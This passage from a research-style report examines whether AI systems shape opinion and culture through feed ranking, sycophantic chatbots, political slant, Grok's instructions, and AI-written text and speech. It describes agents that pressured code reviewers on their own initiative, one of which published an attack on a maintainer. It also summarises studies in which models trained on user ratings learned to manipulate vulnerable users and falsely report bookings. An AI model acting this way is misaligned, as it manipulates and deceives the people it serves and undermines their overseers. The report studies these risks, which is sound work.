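OpenAI had not planned any of this, and the users had apparently not opened ChatGPT to start a movement, so no human was directing the persona when it won over its first user. Human direction came in when that user read the manifesto and decided to post it where strangers would see it. People were credulous throughout, passing on the messages because they thought a conscious machine had written them.

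Selection could make the personas seem to be trying to spread even if no chatbot had planned it. Suppose one in 10,000 long conversations happens to produce a text containing a request to pass it on. A million conversations would produce 100 such texts. Strangers would see many of those 100 and almost nothing from the other conversations, so nearly all the personas they came across would seem to want to spread.

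Lopez's examples come largely from what users chose to post, so they cannot show how common the experience is. They also cannot show whether a chatbot drew an ordinary person into mysticism or someone already interested in mysticism led a chatbot that tends to agree with its users to talk that way.

### Why the targets were individuals

| Case | Task a person set | Who chose to influence anyone | Who saw the message | Result |
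|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Fix bugs and blog about it | Probably the agent | Shambaugh, then a wide online audience | Code refused; some commenters sided with the agent |
| AISI's test | Solve a security challenge | The agent | A maintainer and a few others | Maintainer refused |
| Moltbook | Take part in a forum; other instructions mostly unknown | Often people, it seems | Other agents, then the public through screenshots | Wide publicity; no measure of opinion |
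| Truth Terminal | Post in character on X | The model and its keeper | Users of X | Strangers bought a cryptocurrency |
| Personas spread by users | Ordinary conversation | Nobody at first, then the users | One user, then online communities | Some users convinced; numbers unknown |

The cases in the first two rows are the only good evidence that agents have tried to influence people on their own initiative, and both involved code that needed a reviewer's approval. An agent in that position has a reason to pressure the reviewer but hardly any reason to care what the public thinks. MJ Rathbun's post was public, but Shambaugh was the person who could accept the code. An agent told to raise money or build a following would have a reason to influence the public, because it could succeed only by winning over many people.

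Both volunteers were also unusually hard to pressure. Reviewing strangers' code involves rejecting some of it, and both had time to examine the material closely. An ordinary reader who sees a few posts about a local tax has less reason to be suspicious and may never learn that an agent wrote them.

We may also know about these cases only because the agents were clumsy. MJ Rathbun sent Shambaugh the link to its attack, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving their systems. If an agent had instead persuaded a maintainer to accept its code with a friendly, accurate and slightly one-sided message, there would have been no incident to report.

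## Can AI systems shift opinion when nobody is trying to?

The agent that pressed a software maintainer to approve its code had a reason to seek his approval. But most people encounter AI in feeds and chatbots, whose makers usually want clicks, time or good ratings, and any change in users' opinions may be a by-product. The best evidence of such a change comes from X, where seven weeks of seeing posts ranked by the platform moved some users' political views to the right. In experiments, slanted chatbots and writing assistants also shift people's opinions, often without their noticing the slant, but it is less clear that ordinary chatbot answers do.

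### Why counting clicks can change the reader

Suppose an app shows a man either neutral or partisan posts each day for 30 days, and its makers measure success only in clicks. He starts out neutral, and clicks once a day when shown neutral posts but only half as often, on average, when shown partisan ones. Each day of partisan posts has a 20% chance of making him permanently partisan, after which he clicks on partisan posts twice a day.

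Neutral posts earn 30 clicks over the month. If the app always shows partisan posts, the chance that he is still neutral at the start of day *t* is 0.8ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected number of clicks is:

*clicks on day t = 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ⁻¹ + 2 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ⁻¹)*

| Day | Chance he is still neutral | Clicks on partisan posts that day | Total so far, partisan posts | Total so far, neutral posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
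| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 64% | 1.04 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 6 | 33% | 1.51 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.80 | 13.3 | 10 |
| 30 | 0.2% | 2.00 | 52.5 | 30 |

Software that maximizes clicks over the whole month shows the user partisan posts, because they get 52.5 clicks in that time and neutral posts get 30. Software that maximizes only today's clicks shows him neutral posts every day, because a neutral post gets one click and a partisan post gets half a click. The people who built either version need not have any opinion about politics.

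If the first version has only learned by trial and error that this sequence of posts leads to more clicks, the change in his politics is a side effect. That version would be acting on its own initiative only if it predicted the change and showed him the posts for that reason.

A recommender system that considers only today's clicks can still make a user partisan, because recommenders often try different posts to learn what users like. If it shows partisan posts on a random 5% of days, the user has a 1% chance each day of becoming a partisan, which adds up to 26% over a month and 97% over a year. Once he has changed, partisan posts get more clicks the same day, so even this system will come to favour them.

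The incentive depends on the 20% daily chance, which is an invented figure. If the chance were below about 3%, neutral posts would do better even over the whole month. The example shows how a feed could come to change people, but we would need experiments on real feeds to know if this happens.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) described the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. If a company judges a news recommender by how well it predicts clicks, the recommender can score better by learning more about its readers or by making its readership easier to predict. They call the incentive to change the readership "hidden" if the software's learning method does not respond to it, as with the short-sighted app.

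Krueger and colleagues found that a seemingly harmless change in training can lead programs to act on an incentive to influence what they will face later. They trained many programs side by side, each learning only from immediate results, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. This selection favoured programs whose earlier choices had happened to make their later task easier. In a simulated news service, it made predictions more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built some drift in those interests into the simulation, so the result measures how much selection adds to it.

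A company does something similar if it tries ten versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks. In the example above, a version that happened to show partisan posts would win by 52.5 to 30, and the engineers might see only the totals.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes move towards whatever the feed makes convenient. A recommender that planned ahead made all the users' tastes nearly the same, and a short-sighted one did so to a lesser degree. The planner scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted system 5.71, but the planner's users had come to like posts they would not have valued at the start. Judged by the users' original tastes, the same posts scored −0.08 for the planner and 1.99 for the short-sighted system.

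The researchers then trained a planner with a penalty for changing people's tastes. It scored 6.21 when judged by users' original tastes, but its engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but it is about 30% of the unrestrained planner's engagement, and few companies would willingly give up that much. They also say they designed the simulation so that changing people's preferences would increase engagement, which may not be true of every real feed.

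### Approval instead of clicks

Chatbot developers can train a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. This creates the same kind of incentive, because a model can get better ratings by telling users what they want to hear.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on user ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings. In conversations about politics, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme. It already agreed with users a good deal before this training.

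In simulated therapy conversations, users described urges such as wanting to take drugs. When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to encourage those users while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It identified the 2% by details of their background, even when the text did not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between the retrained model and the original.

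Removing bad conversations from the training data helped in some cases and backfired in others. In one task, the model had learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through. Filtering the training data stopped the false claims, but the model then learned to talk customers out of booking.

Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and in the political conversations every user rewarded agreement. They measured what the model said, not whether anyone's opinion changed. The study does show why an average over all users is a poor way to detect this kind of influence. If a chatbot shifts the opinions of 2% of its users by 10 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average moves by 0.2 points.

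### What happened when researchers changed real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran several experiments on consenting users of Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes one with more than 20,000 participants on each platform, some of whom got a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

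Another of these experiments tested whether echo chambers polarize people. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For some of them, Facebook ranked content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower, which reduced it to 36.2% of what they saw, compared with 53.7% in the comparison group. None of eight measures of attitude changed detectably, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims. A third experiment, which removed reshared posts, did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

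Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran an experiment on X without the platform's help. Their 1,256 participants, all American X users, installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence. Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved posts with at least four of these signs down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

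People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes, which sounds like a lot mainly because those attitudes change slowly. Anger and sadness shifted by 4 to 5 points while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

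This experiment shows how hostile posts affect people, but not that X's ranking supplies more of them than a simple feed would. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* comes closer, reporting that users thought worse of their political opponents after reading tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. But the researchers asked for users' views right after each tweet, so the effect may have been brief.

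### Switching X's ranking on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. X lets people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

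Switching it off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, as on Facebook. Switching it on did:

| Among users who began on the chronological feed | Stayed on it | Switched to the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
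| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The ranking did not change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. The results seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed, but the sample was too small to be sure of this.

The accounts people followed help explain why switching the ranking off did not reverse its effect. The ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some users followed them, which kept those accounts in their chronological feeds too. The researchers found that among people who had been moved to the ranked feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Following an account is therefore a little like the permanent change in the 30-day example. If most Facebook users had already built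 their lists of friends and pages under its ranking, switching the ranking off for three months in 2020 came too late to show its effect.

The ranking changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which change moved opinions. Conservative posts rose only from about 15% to 17% of the feed, while posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Users may have changed their minds because they saw more posts from activists, less news, or both.

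The comparison that found an effect has other limitations. It involved 1,206 people who had all earlier chosen to avoid the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but people who make that choice may still respond differently to the ranking. The result also covers only one platform in one summer.

Still, if nobody at X had set out to move users to the right, this is strong evidence against the claim that AI needs human direction to shape opinion. The effect probably didn't depend on users believing hype or mistaking the source either, since ranking can work without both. Uncritical acceptance is harder to rule out, because nobody checked whether the posts were true or how carefully users weighed them.

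### Why the feed experiments disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is 3.6 points on a 100-point scale if people's ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. The shifts of 2 to 2.5 points on X would be too small to rule out. The overall shift in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment was 0.12 standard deviations, right at the threshold.

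The experiments also changed different things, such as how many posts people saw from their own side or how many hostile posts they saw. Political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's Facebook feed. The researcher's blog post *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* reports that Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than a chronological feed would have. Turning the ranking off was therefore unlikely to reduce their exposure to such content.

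A more recent large field experiment suggests that changing the ranking rule itself can matter. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rules, four of which aimed to reduce polarisation. Three of the ten planned outcomes, including polarisation, changed significantly.

All these experiments miss one way ranking could shape opinion. Clementson (2026) points out in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people who post learn what gets attention and produce more of it. Suppose a politician finds that angry posts travel further and starts writing only angry ones. Her followers see them whether their own feed is ranked or chronological, so an experiment that compares the two groups will miss the effect. The total influence of ranking could therefore be larger than any of these studies found, but measuring it would require comparing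 whole populations. Engineers can't easily predict this influence either. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* gives the history of Facebook's ranking as an example of how little control they had over the outcome once users began adapting to each new rule.

### The chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and praising absurd plans, and three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. This explanation closely matches what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier.

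OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company had not intended to make the model flattering, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, but nobody measured whether the update changed their opinions in the few days it was live.

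In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about political topics. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot. They also considered it unbiased and the challenging one highly biased, so their sense of bias was a poor guide to which chatbot was reinforcing their opinions.

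Sycophancy pushes people in different directions, which makes it hard to see in an opinion poll. Suppose six out of ten residents rate the library tax at 60 and the other four rate it at 40, for an average of 52. A flattering chatbot then moves each resident 5 points further in the direction they already leaned. The average rises only 1 point, to 53, but the gap between the two groups grows from 20 points to 30.

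### Slant in ordinary answers

A slant that is the same for everyone could move average opinion much more. In a study published in 2025, political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. People thought nearly all the models leaned left, and Democrats often agreed with Republicans about this. Answers seemed less slanted when the researchers asked the models to be neutral. The findings suggest that many models have a political lean that their developers may never have chosen, though an answer that seems slanted can still be accurate.

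It is harder to show that this direction influences users. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates' policies with one of three models. Nobody told the models to persuade. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, equivalent to about two in every hundred switching sides. However, the study had no neutral chat for comparison, so the models may not have caused all of the change.

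The experiment mentioned earlier in which models simply discussed a political topic did have such a comparison, so it deserves more weight. It found no effect. But the two studies used different models and subjects, and a conversation about two candidates gives a slanted model more chances to favour one of them.

Fisher and colleagues, in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, deliberately built political slants into a chatbot. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version and let them ask it whatever they liked. Participants formed opinions on obscure policies and, playing a mayor, divided extra money between services such as education and public safety. With the slanted versions, both opinions and budgets moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it was the opposite of the participant's own. People who said they knew more about AI moved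 a little less, but the link was weak.

The experiment shows that people take on a slant they have not asked for. But those chatbots were given openly partisan instructions, and a model's accidental slant is probably milder, so an ordinary chatbot is likely to have smaller effects.

### Slanted help with writing

Someone who uses AI to write an email or a comment may not think of it as a source of opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had set to favour one answer. They were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to write a post supporting that answer, and their views also moved towards it in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice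 that the assistant was slanted.

People who wrote what an assistant suggested later gave the same view in a survey, which a wish to finish sooner would not explain. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, found the same effect among 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Reading similar suggestions as plain text changed participants' views less than receiving suggestions while writing, so the influence did not come only from learning new arguments.

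Again, most participants were unaware of the slant or its influence on them. Warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. In the ChatGPT experiment described earlier, by contrast, a warning about partisan bias reduced persuasion by 28%. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot's argument than a sentence they have just accepted as their own.

The researchers in these studies chose the slant, so a person did direct the system. But users would see the same suggestions if the slant had come from the training text, so there is no obvious reason why an equally strong accidental slant would have less effect. Nobody has established how often everyday assistants have a slant that strong on political subjects.

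### How many people get political information this way?

Only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 midterms, but about two in five voters in the political consultants' survey mentioned earlier had received such information from an AI search summary. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that 1% of those surveyed named AI as their most credible source of election information. Belief in hype therefore cannot explain much of AI's reach among voters.

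Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure for chatbots in an earlier British survey, estimating that up to 13% of eligible voters had asked one for political information in the week before the 2024 general election. In experiments, they also found that conversations with AI improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web did. An unplanned effect on opinion can therefore be good if people change their minds because they are better informed.

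Rival parties' adverts largely cancel each other out, but nothing similar offsets a slant that most popular chatbots share. Campaigns have begun to respond by trying to influence the sources that chatbots draw on, though this is deliberate persuasion rather than an undirected effect.

### Where a side effect becomes direction

Suppliers can also change a chatbot's politics on purpose. The clearest examples come from 2025 and concern Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into X:

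| Month | What happened | Degree of direction |
|---|---|---|
| February | Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Chosen goal |
| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, after someone had changed its instructions | Chosen message |
| July | New instructions told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them | Chosen goal, though a loose one |
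| July | Grok praised Hitler | Side effect of changes to its instructions |
| July | The new Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions | Side effect, by xAI's account |

In February and May, xAI blamed employees who had acted without approval. The lack of approval affects who should be held responsible, but in both cases a person had decided what Grok should tell the public. Grok's praise for Hitler was apparently unintended, although somebody had wanted Grok to be blunter. xAI apologised and blamed a code change that had left Grok too ready to echo extremist posts by X users.

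Deliberate changes to an AI system can also fail to have the intended effect. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, but to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. The newspaper did not measure users' opinions, so the effect on the public is unknown.

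It is harder to tell whether X intends its feed to shift opinion, because outsiders cannot see why the company ranks posts as it does. The feed experiment took place in 2023, after Musk bought the company but a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues cite research showing that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners, which makes an unintended effect more plausible. Later evidence suggests intent. The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing* reports that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, far more than for other prominent accounts. But Trump had survived an assassination attempt that day, so interest in Musk's posts could have risen sharply without any change to the ranking.

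Theo Serlin of King's College London compared people who had used Twitter before Musk bought it with people who had not. He told Straight Arrow News, in *Social media like X changes your politics whether you want it to*, that the users became more conservative relative to the others. The shift could reflect how the site ranks posts, new rules on what people may post, the departure of left-wing users, or Musk's own posts. Serlin sees it as a sign of how much power the owners of such sites have to persuade.

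In the oddest of these cases, Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions. xAI said that the model, having identified xAI as its maker, searched for what the company or Musk had said in order to align its answers with theirs. If that is right, a chatbot could pass its owner's opinions on to users without the owner or anyone else asking it to.

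## Is machine-made content changing language, art and other parts of culture?

A chatbot can spread its owner's opinions, but it can also spread words that make no argument. After ChatGPT's release, people on podcasts began to say "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" more often, and the largest study of this change attributes it to ChatGPT. AI has also helped to write between a tenth and a third of English web pages, and it made more than half of the new music on one streaming service's busiest days. However, people seem to read and hear much less of this material than its volume suggests. In experiments, AI help makes different people's work more alike, but it is unclear how much this has narrowed culture outside the experiments.

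### Making, selecting and passing on

Researchers who study cultural evolution split cultural change into three processes. Somebody makes a variant, such as a phrase, a tune or a plot. People select some variants and neglect others, and the ones they keep pass from person to person, often changing on the way. In "Machine culture" (2023), Brinkmann and colleagues extended this account to machines that generate, select and transmit variants, as *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises it. AI can enter at each point:

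| Process | What AI does | In the library town |
|---|---|---|
| Making | Writes, draws and composes | The chatbot comes up with "the library pledge" |
| Selecting | Ranks posts, recommends songs, picks one wording over another | A feed shows posts with the phrase to more people |
| Passing on | Repeats a variant in thousands of separate conversations | Residents read the phrase and say it to their neighbours |

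A variant has to get through all three to become part of a culture, and some machine inventions do. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) used an experiment and a simulation to study when people keep a strategy that a machine discovered. They have to be able to learn it, teach it to others and see that it works. In the board game Go, for example, professionals made better and more original moves after programs began to beat the best players, as Shin and colleagues reported in 2023. AI can therefore add variety to a culture as well as reduce it. "Delve" has no comparable practical advantage over "explore", so it is less obvious why anyone would pick it up.

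### How much of the web does AI write?

Most counts of AI writing on the web start from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web roughly once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimated that about 24% of the archive's text pages in August 2026 contained writing that AI had produced or edited. That share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center study of English pages only, found significant signs of AI in 10% of them in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

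Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by a marketing firm, reports that about half of new English articles online in early 2026 were written mostly by AI, a share that had barely changed for a year. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers, published in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% as at least partly AI-written. Some of these researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector.

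The share of machine-made content is lower for the whole web than for new articles because the whole web includes old pages. That doesn't explain why Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8% of English-only pages while the Pew researchers found 10%. Both teams used the same archive and the same free detector, a month apart.

### What the detectors get wrong

An AI-text detector looks for patterns of wording that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. It makes false positives, which are human texts that it flags as AI, and it misses some AI texts. If researchers know how often each error happens, they can correct the total:

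*true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share of AI pages caught − false positive rate)*

If a detector flags 10% of pages, and it wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches 80% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (0.10 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 11%. Visokay and colleagues made a similar correction, but with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of site, while the Pew team reported the share flagged.

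The correction alone probably doesn't explain the gap. It would turn 10% into 32.8% only if the detector caught about 28% of AI pages, but Graphite found that Pangram's commercial version missed at most 3.5% of articles written entirely by AI. The two teams may also have classified pages that AI only edited differently, and Visokay and colleagues left out very short pages. Until someone reconciles the estimates, it is safest to say that AI wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages.

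False positives matter most where AI-written text is rare. Pew Research Center reports in the methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* that the free detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed. Pew also found signs of AI on about 1% of university and government pages in 2026, so most of those pages may be false alarms.

Detection errors that hardly affect an estimate of the total amount of AI writing can be serious for an individual writer. The three commercial detectors in Graphite's study flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles published before ChatGPT. At those rates, they would wrongly flag between 14 and 18 stories in a competition with 1,000 human-written entries. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which placed its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged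 nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and a detector's score can't prove whether that is true.

### Who reads it, and who listens?

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated its share at 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small local businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected, which include the Internet Archive and the Financial Times. Russell and colleagues found a similar pattern in newspapers, where a detector flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones.

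Opinion pages at The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal are an exception. The detector flagged 4.5% of their recent opinion articles, compared with 0.7% of their news articles. Many of the flagged opinion pieces came from prominent guest writers, including senators and Nobel prize winners. Readers would seldom have known, because only 7 of 200 flagged newspaper articles that researchers checked by hand disclosed any use of AI.

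Search engines also seem to favour human writing. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports Graphite's finding that people wrote 86% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 82% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. If half of all candidate articles were AI-written, an AI article would be about one-sixth as likely to rank as a human one. The disadvantage may be smaller, since many of the ranking articles may predate ChatGPT.

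The gap between supply and attention is clearest in music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the French streaming service received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, and many of those streams came from fraudsters, who upload tracks and use software to play them repeatedly to earn royalties. Deezer judged up to 85% of AI tracks' streams in 2025 to be fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across its catalogue. If the 85% still applied in 2026, plays of AI music by real people made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

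Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which lowers these numbers, so AI music may do better on services that recommend it. But listeners don't seem eager for more. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell over about six months. The article also reports no lasting rise in listening to match the uploads.

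Most people can't tell AI-made songs from human ones. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for Deezer, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant getting all three right, people did worse than the 12.5% expected from random guessing, perhaps because they took the AI songs for human ones.

Listeners may also own AI music without realising. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Yet about 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 brought at least one such track with them. The two figures come from different groups, and one track in a collection of hundreds was enough to count. Deezer says its detector wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At exactly that rate, a library of 1,000 human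 tracks would have a 9.5% chance of containing a false alarm. That is too low to explain the 57%, but the error rate is Deezer's own figure, and Deezer sells the detector. Mistaking the source is evidently common in music, but these figures don't show whether it has changed anyone's taste.

### From chatbots into speech

Bestvater and colleagues found that the frequency of 27 words and phrases that AI favours, including "pivotal" and "tapestry", more than doubled on the web between early 2023 and early 2026. But they counted pages written by AI too, so people's own language might not have changed. Speech is a better test because people can't paste AI-written text into a conversation.

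Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended the study to April 2026. They first had GPT models polish thousands of texts written before ChatGPT, and scored each word by how much more common it became in the polished versions. "Delve" scored at or near the top. They then collected podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) in which at least two people talked and a program trained on human judgements classed the speech as unscripted.

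The researchers needed to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared. For this they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, chosen so that the mix had followed the same path as "delve" before the release. Suppose the mix predicts that 2.5% of episodes in a later month will contain "delve", and 3.6% do. The word is then 44% above its expected level. That is the size of the rise Yakura and colleagues found in science and technology podcasts, but it did not last:

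| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | In the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |

In sports podcasts, the word was 7% below its expected level in the earlier period. The rise was clearest in science and technology (confidence interval 22% to 63%), while the increases in education and the general sample could have been due to chance. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 rose in science and technology podcasts and 8 fell, but only 13 of the rises and 2 of the falls were statistically credible. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has remained elevated.

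These words may already have been becoming fashionable, and ChatGPT may have picked them up from its training text. The synthetic control partly accounts for this by matching each word's earlier trend. Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 28 false release dates, all early enough to exclude the ChatGPT period. If use of the words had already been accelerating on its own, the analysis should have found an acceleration at some of those dates. The average change at the false dates was close to zero (0.0004 on the study's scale of acceleration, compared with 0.033 at the real release). Something else that happened in late 2022 could still have contributed. The boom in AI research, for instance, made people say "GPU" more often, but it gave them no particular reason to use words like "meticulous".

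To test whether a chatbot can have this effect on a speaker, the researchers ran an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with an AI partner that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the AI's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Because the researchers assigned the synonyms at random, fashions in word use can't explain the difference. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the AI's choice of words.

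Yakura and colleagues say the effect was about as large as in studies of people picking up words from human conversation partners. They tested people minutes after the game, so the results can't show how long the habit lasts. Use of "delve" in the podcasts began to fall around mid-2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o to free users and more people were recognising the word as a sign of AI writing. A chatbot's influence on vocabulary may be easy to reverse once people notice it.

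### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested whether AI affects the content of people's writing. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or for up to five. Readers who didn't know which stories had AI help rated them for novelty and for usefulness, which included whether a story was good enough to publish. They rated stories by writers who could get five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than stories by people who worked alone. But stories by writers who could get one idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than stories by people who worked alone.

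Both results can hold because raters judge stories one at a time. Suppose ten residents each design a poster for the library. Working alone, they produce ten different designs, some of them dull. If each asks a chatbot, six may end up with an open book turning into a bird. Each of the six looks more original than what its maker would have drawn alone, and only someone who saw them together would notice how similar they are. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites two similar findings. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with a model produced less varied essays as a group. Anderson and colleagues found the same for lists of ideas, even though each person felt more productive.

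*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) shows that writing can converge toward one culture's style. In the study, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about subjects such as a favourite food or festival, some of them with an AI that suggested how to continue. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing closer to the Americans'. The AI tended to suggest pizza as their favourite food and Christmas as their favourite holiday. The slanted writing assistants that shifted political views worked in a similar way. However, the study measured only what people wrote while they were receiving suggestions, not how they wrote afterwards.

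### How alike are the models themselves?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different chatbots give much the same answers, which means their users could all drift the same way. In its best-known example, researchers asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

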